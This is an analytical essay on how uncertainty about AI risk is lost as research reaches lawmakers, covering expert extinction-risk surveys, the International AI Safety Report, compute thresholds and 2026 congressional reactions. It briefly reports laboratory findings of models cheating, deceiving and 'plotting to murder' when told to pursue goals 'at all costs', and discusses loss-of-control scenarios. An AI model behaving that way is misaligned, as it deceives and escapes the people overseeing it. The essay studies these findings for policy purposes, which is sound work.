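Advocates often present safety measures as ways to achieve what lawmakers already want. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Jess Whittlestone suggests measures that could appeal to a government with other priorities. Using AI to develop vaccines would help the economy and protect against engineered diseases. Monitoring what new models can do would help officials spot useful technology as well as threats. Preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks makes sense whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction. Whittlestone insists that the other benefits must be real, and warns against introducing safety policies under false pretences.

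*AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports a campaign to win Republican support for AI safeguards. Companies also adapt their arguments to what lawmakers value. At the Senate hearings, Altman asked that new laws not stop small companies from innovating, although he ran one of the largest AI developers. García Martínez recommends giving every party the same message, because politicians compare what they have been told and lose trust in someone whose message changes.

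Borrowing an argument from another cause can also have consequences the advocate doesn't want. Safety advocates and national security hawks can both support limits on chip exports, but the hawks want America to stay ahead of China. A senator who supports the limits for that reason may well vote against anything that slows American developers.

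## How uncertainty is lost between a study and a bill

People shorten research findings as they pass them on to legislators. A long review becomes a summary, then a briefing note, then perhaps one line in a speech. Compression of uncertainty is the loss of ranges, conditions and dissent along the way. It can make a danger look either more certain or less serious than researchers think it is.

Sometimes a finding loses its context in very few steps. To promote the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, the Office of Rep. Sherman tells readers that researchers have identified models capable of cheating, deception and "even plotting to murder", but doesn't say where the behaviour occurred. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes similar findings as relatively simple examples that researchers elicited in laboratories, in one case after telling a model to reach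 its goal "at all costs". Someone who reads only the Office's statement could easily think that a chatbot had plotted against a customer.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty about a quantity is the easiest kind to report, but it can still be lost. A lawmaker who hears only that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AGI by 2050 doesn't learn that the middle half of the forecast covers 26 years.

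Uncertainty can also concern how something works. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a faulty AI system to reveal its faults on minor tasks, while many safety researchers think a capable system might hide them. A wider range of dates doesn't cover this uncertainty, because each view of how AI behaves produces its own range. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, calls this structural uncertainty. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warn in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* that experts tend to underestimate it.

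Uncertainty can also take the form of disagreement among experts, each of whom may feel quite sure. Suppose ten researchers on one panel all put the chance of some disaster at 10%, while on another panel five say 0% and five say 20%. Both panels average 10%, though nobody on the second believes that figure. Only the second panel has a dispute that evidence might settle, and a committee would learn more from hearing both sides of it than from the average.

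A legislator can allow a margin for an uncertain date, look for a policy that works under two competing accounts of how AI behaves, and ask experts who disagree what would change their minds. But a legislator can't tell from a single percentage which of these responses is needed.

### Who sounds most certain

James March and Herbert Simon called this kind of loss "uncertainty absorption" in their 1958 book *Organizations*. It happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next person can't check the reasoning and has to trust the sender, which gives the sender influence.

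Suppose a tester finds that a model broke into an undefended simulated network in six of ten attempts. The tester's manager writes that the model can attack undefended networks. A senator's aide shortens this to "it can hack networks", and the senator tells a hearing that AI can now hack American companies. Nobody has lied, and most of the shortening was necessary, since a senator can't read every test result. But the senator can't tell from the aide's summary that the network had no defenders.

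In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people who produced the evidence on accuracy knew its weaknesses, and opponents of the missiles doubted it even more. The most confident people were committed to the missiles and used the test results but had not produced them. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the research therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough".

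In AI policy, MacKenzie's "certainty trough", the group more certain of a finding than the researchers who produced it, might contain campaigners, company lobbyists and congressional staff who have read the summaries but not the studies. That would matter a good deal, because lawmakers talk to these people most. But this is a guess, since MacKenzie studied missiles, and AI insiders sometimes make very confident public statements.

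### Climate reports and the International AI Safety Report

IPCC authors express certainty on two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence is a judgement about how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues say readers should not treat these levels as probabilities. Each term on the likelihood scale stands for a range of probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

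When evidence is limited and agreement is low, report writers give those two ratings without assigning a confidence level. They also explain in the chapter how they judged the evidence, which the guidance calls a traceable account, so a reader who doubts a word in the summary can look up the reasons for it.

Bengio and colleagues mostly use ordinary phrases to express uncertainty. They also treat loss of control differently in the chapter on the subject than in the executive summary, which many more policymakers will read.

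| Point | Chapter | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Regaining control | Extremely costly or impossible | No clear path to it |
| Worst outcome | Some experts think human extinction is plausible | Not mentioned |
| Disagreement | Expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly" | Not mentioned in the paragraph on loss of control |
| Current systems | Early signs of relevant capabilities, but too weak to cause loss of control | They lack the capabilities but are improving in relevant areas |

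These omissions don't favour one side, because the summary leaves out both the possibility of extinction and the experts who consider the whole scenario implausible. Lack of space doesn't fully explain them, since the same summary includes economists' disagreement about jobs.

The climate panel's terms would have helped here. The chapter concludes that there is still too little evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies could develop into loss of control. Under the IPCC's rules, the chapter would probably have used the four-word summary "limited evidence, low agreement".

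The likelihood scale would work less well. On it, a 5% chance is "very unlikely", which a legislator could reasonably take as permission to ignore the risk. Yet few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that readers may interpret such terms differently depending on how severe the consequences are, and they encourage authors to describe unlikely but severe outcomes. IPCC authors have also combined the two scales inconsistently. It is safer to give the probability of extinction or mass death as a number than to describe it in words.

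Claims also lose their dates between a study and a bill. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025, so their phrase "current systems" means the systems of that year. A lawmaker who repeated it after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 would have been describing models at least seven months out of date.

A retelling can also restore what a summary left out. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reported that experts' views on loss of control vary widely, which the summary's paragraph on the subject omits. heise online, a German technology news site, called existing safety practices "insufficient" in the headline of its article *AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio and colleagues find significant limitations in technical safeguards, but also find that the safeguards are improving.

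### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 many people heard that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The claim began with the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, run by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions.

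One group of respondents estimated the probability that people's inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question had no time limit, and the median answer was 10%. A different group answered a broader question about the same outcomes from future AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5%.

These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* calls the 10% figure "weirdly more" than the 5% and suggests that this might just be because different people answered each question. Many answers were also close to the boundary between 5% and 10%, so a few people could move the median a long way.

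Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, a hostile article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, traces the claim's later use. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two technology industry critics, used it three times in their talk *The AI Dilemma*. Harris repeated it in a podcast, a television interview and a New York Times article, and the physicist Max Tegmark made the same claim in Time.

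| Version | Range | Conditions | Sample | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The survey question | Median of 10%, with all answers available | Loss of control; extinction or permanent disempowerment; no time limit | 162 people | A related question had a median of 5% |
| The talk | "10 percent or greater" | Disempowerment disappears | "Over 700 top academics and researchers" | The other half goes unmentioned |
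| Harris's social media post | 10% | "EVERYONE DIES" | "50%", without saying of whom | Only what "50%" implies |
| The popular version | 10% | Extinction from AI | "Half of all AI researchers" | Only what "half" implies |

None of these versions appeared in a bill or a hearing, so this case shows only how a number enters the debate around lawmakers.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 81 people had given a figure of 10% or more. This is a fairly minor weakness, although Techdirt treats it as fatal. AI Impacts chose at random who would see the question, so the 162 people who answered it should resemble all 738 respondents, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The 83% who didn't respond to the survey are a bigger problem, because nobody knows what they would have said.

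A third question went to many more people. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then estimate the long-run effect on humanity. About half (48%) again gave a chance of at least 10%, this time to an effect that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 25% gave it no chance. The median was 5% and the mean was 14%, so reporting the mean instead of the median nearly triples the apparent danger.

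Harris could have stated the claim accurately in one sentence: "In a 2022 survey that one in six researchers answered, about half saw at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction, and a quarter saw none." This version is slightly less dramatic, but it would still have alarmed most audiences.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by its lead researcher, Katja Grace, reports medians of 5% or 10% for three versions of the extinction question. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, which makes it unlikely that a few very worried respondents produced the result.

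A stable number may still be inaccurate. Grace sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and treats them as rough estimates that justify a closer look. They are useful because they show that some people who work in AI are worried. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objects that the survey still left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there might well have given different answers.

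The press also simplified the survey results. Gizmodo's headline for the 2023 survey, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presents the median of a wide range of guesses as a joint finding, like the risk of a side effect measured in a drug trial. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against the opposite misreading, that only 5% of researchers expect a disaster. Time's article *Katja Grace* reports that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, but in the 2022 survey, 69% wanted society to give it more priority and 11% wanted less.

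### From a post to Congress in three days

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune (2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, saying that developers believe AI could cause extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)".

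By Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action.

| Stage | Range | Conditions | Whose view | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post, 8 September | None, only "could" | By the end of the decade | "The people building AI" | None |
| Hubinger's reply | More than 10% | Within the next decade | His own | None |
| News explainer, 9 September | "Non-zero" | In the next decade, "if the worst fears come true" | "AI researchers" | Not in the opening lines |
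| Report from Congress, 11 September | "Could" | In the next decade | "Anthropic insiders" | One senior Democrat thinks Coxon is wrong |
| Members' calls for action | Mostly none | Mostly none | "Experts" or nobody | Some ask for caution |

Coxon's deadline was about four years away and Hubinger's was ten, but *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes both as warnings about "the next decade". It also quotes Marks without the words in brackets. These are small changes that any reporter might make, but for a legislator, the difference between four years and ten could decide whether there is time to write a careful law.

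Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) replaced Hubinger's number with a more reassuring phrase, reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction. One in a billion is also non-zero, so the phrase hides how alarming his estimate was. The headline is still very frightening, so a reader would come away more afraid without learning what the estimate was.

Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That may matter more to a lawmaker than any percentage, and a committee can investigate it by asking the company for its plan. Solender's account of the reaction in Congress doesn't mention the claim.

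The main bills, Ted Lieu's kill switch bill and Bernie Sanders's moratorium on data centres, predated the posts. Lieu used the warnings to promote his bill, and Sanders announced that a ban on superintelligence would follow. These bills also don't depend on a particular probability. The proposal summarised by Sanders and Casar would ban systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and that definition is the same whether the danger is 1% or 50%. So in this case, losing the probabilities probably affected how urgently members spoke more than what they proposed.

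But urgency can also make a problem look simpler than it is. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that reducing the national debt is complicated but regulating AI is "so straightforward", a view few researchers would share. Members of Congress could sometimes get more detail. For example, Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from the leading AI companies was due to speak. The announced list didn't include a prominent sceptic either, so senators may have heard little about how much researchers disagree.

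One Democrat, the senior member of a House committee, reacted differently. Speaking anonymously, the lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Discounting such predictions is a sensible rule for someone who meets lobbyists every day, since most of them exaggerate. But if the lawmaker applies the rule to everyone, a researcher who sincerely believes in a 10% risk has to understate it to be taken seriously. The lawmaker would then hear milder estimates than researchers hold and might conclude that few of them are worried.

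MacKenzie's trough only partly fits these events. Hubinger, an insider, gave a probability and a time frame, and Landsman, who is further from the research, thought the matter straightforward. But Coxon, who had spent three years training frontier models, gave no probability, and the anonymous Democrat, who was about as far from the research as Landsman, was equally sure of the opposite.

### From a rough measure to a legal line

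A compute threshold is a legal line set by the computing power used to train a model, or by its price. Researchers usually measure this power in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. They estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments in the training data

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Training one of the same size on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover only the second model, although nobody would notice much difference between the two.

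The research behind such thresholds shows that models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, but not how much compute it takes before a model can help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Those abilities also depend on the data, the training method and the tools the model can use. Compute appeals to legislators because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

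California's SB 1047 at first made some allowance for these doubts. An early version, which the state Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or models that people could reasonably expect to perform about as well. The second test would have covered a model that reached the same ability with less compute, but it would also have led to arguments about what counts as similar performance. The final version dropped that test and covered only models that passed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

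When the price of computing halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations, so a dollar threshold exempts some models that it would have covered before. A threshold in operations covers more models as prices fall, because more companies can afford to cross it. Since the final SB 1047 required both, the dollar threshold would gradually have become the only one that determined which models were covered. The AI Kill Switch Act's dollar threshold would also weaken unless officials revised it.

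Methods have also changed since legislators chose these numbers. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training and from letting a model use more compute when it answers. SB 53 partly accounts for this by counting later training towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It doesn't count the compute customers use when they run the model, so two models on the same side of the threshold can differ greatly in what they can do.

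The European Union's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing a "systemic risk". California's threshold is 10²⁶, ten times higher, although both legislatures had access to the same research. The difference probably reflects what each legislature wanted to regulate more than anything researchers had discovered about either threshold.

A threshold like this does harm mainly when people forget where it came from. If officials think research found models dangerous above 10²⁶ training operations, they may also think it found smaller models safe. Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 singled out the largest models partly reflected this worry.

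### Doubt as a reason to wait

People can also exaggerate uncertainty when they retell it. Weiss-Blatt reasonably criticizes the 2022 survey for its vague wording and small sample, but ends by advising readers to stay away from "imaginary threats". These flaws mean the survey can't establish a 10% risk of extinction, but they don't show that the risk is zero.

Politicians can also wrongly infer from disagreement among experts that there is nothing to act on yet. Experts do disagree about loss of control, but some of them think the danger is serious, and that kind of disagreement would usually lead people to buy insurance. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may impose rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A government that asks for conclusive evidence is therefore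 choosing which mistake to risk, though people often present this choice as scientific caution.

In September 2026, however, the leading argument for waiting rested on a confident forecast rather than on doubt. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP report, quotes the House speaker, Mike Johnson, as saying that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Nobody can forecast that reliably, but Johnson gave no probability and sounded certain. A legislator who asks Hubinger how he arrived at 10% could fairly ask Johnson to explain his forecast too.

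### What a law or a short speech can keep

The best defence of compression is that lawmakers can't work without it. A company needs to know before it trains a model whether a law applies, and it couldn't work that out from a law covering "models that are probably dangerous, though experts disagree". Other laws also set sharp cutoffs for things that change gradually. Most countries set the voting age at 18, for example, even though judgement develops over years. A fixed number also prevents officials from deciding case by case in favour of companies they like.

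This defence works for the text of a statute, but less well for a bill's explanation, a committee's analysis or a speech, which have room for a few more words.

Speakers have a similar excuse for leaving out uncertainty, since a witness may have five minutes and listeners will remember one message at most. But Kokotajlo fitted his forecast of automated AI research into one sentence of a five-minute talk to senators: "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028." That sentence includes a probability, a date and a warning that this is one person's guess. He was much less careful elsewhere in the talk, where he called having AI systems build their successors "a recipe for disaster" without giving a probability.

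Politicians can also keep uncertainty in their arguments. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, said in a campaign video that he couldn't see the future but wanted action if there was "even a 5% chance" of dangers such as the release of a bioweapon (Common Dreams, 2026). Including the uncertainty arguably made his argument stronger, because showing that disaster is unlikely wouldn't refute it.

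A speaker can nearly always say briefly how many people answered a survey, what outcome they were asked about and by what date, and whether the evidence came from a laboratory. The speaker can also mention in one clause that a substantial minority disagrees. The full spread of answers is harder to fit into a speech, and so is structural uncertainty, because explaining it means describing two different pictures of how AI might behave. Both belong in a written analysis that the speaker can cite.

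A legislature could adapt the IPCC's traceable account. Whenever a committee's analysis cites a forecast or a test result, it could state the question, the number of people or trials, the date and the main objection. This would take an aide a few minutes for each finding. Opponents and journalists could then find the original quickly, though a senator could still exaggerate the finding.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each expert write down an estimate before a group discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on one view and become too confident in it. A committee could similarly ask every witness for written estimates of the same few events a week before a hearing. Senators would then see any disagreement, even if the witnesses were too polite to mention it. The guidance also recommends stating a risk both ways, since people react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying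 than to a 90% chance of surviving.

For thresholds, the most common remedy is regular revision. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make those changes. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security make revisions itself each year. That would be faster, but it would give officials considerable power over who is regulated and give companies a reason to lobby them every year. Even annual revision may come too late, since by May 2026 AI had nearly reached a level that experts had forecast for the end of the year.

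The EU's approach keeps more of the original uncertainty. A model above its compute threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. The company can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. This requires officials who can judge such arguments, and it gives companies less certainty than a fixed rule. But the law treats compute as researchers do, as a reason to look more closely at a model.

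A reviewer could also raise a compute threshold every few years, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ for example, without asking whether compute is still a good predictor of danger. The annual review would be more useful if the law required it to list the models below the threshold that had shown dangerous capabilities in tests, and the models above it that had not. If the first list kept growing, legislators would have evidence that they needed a different measure.
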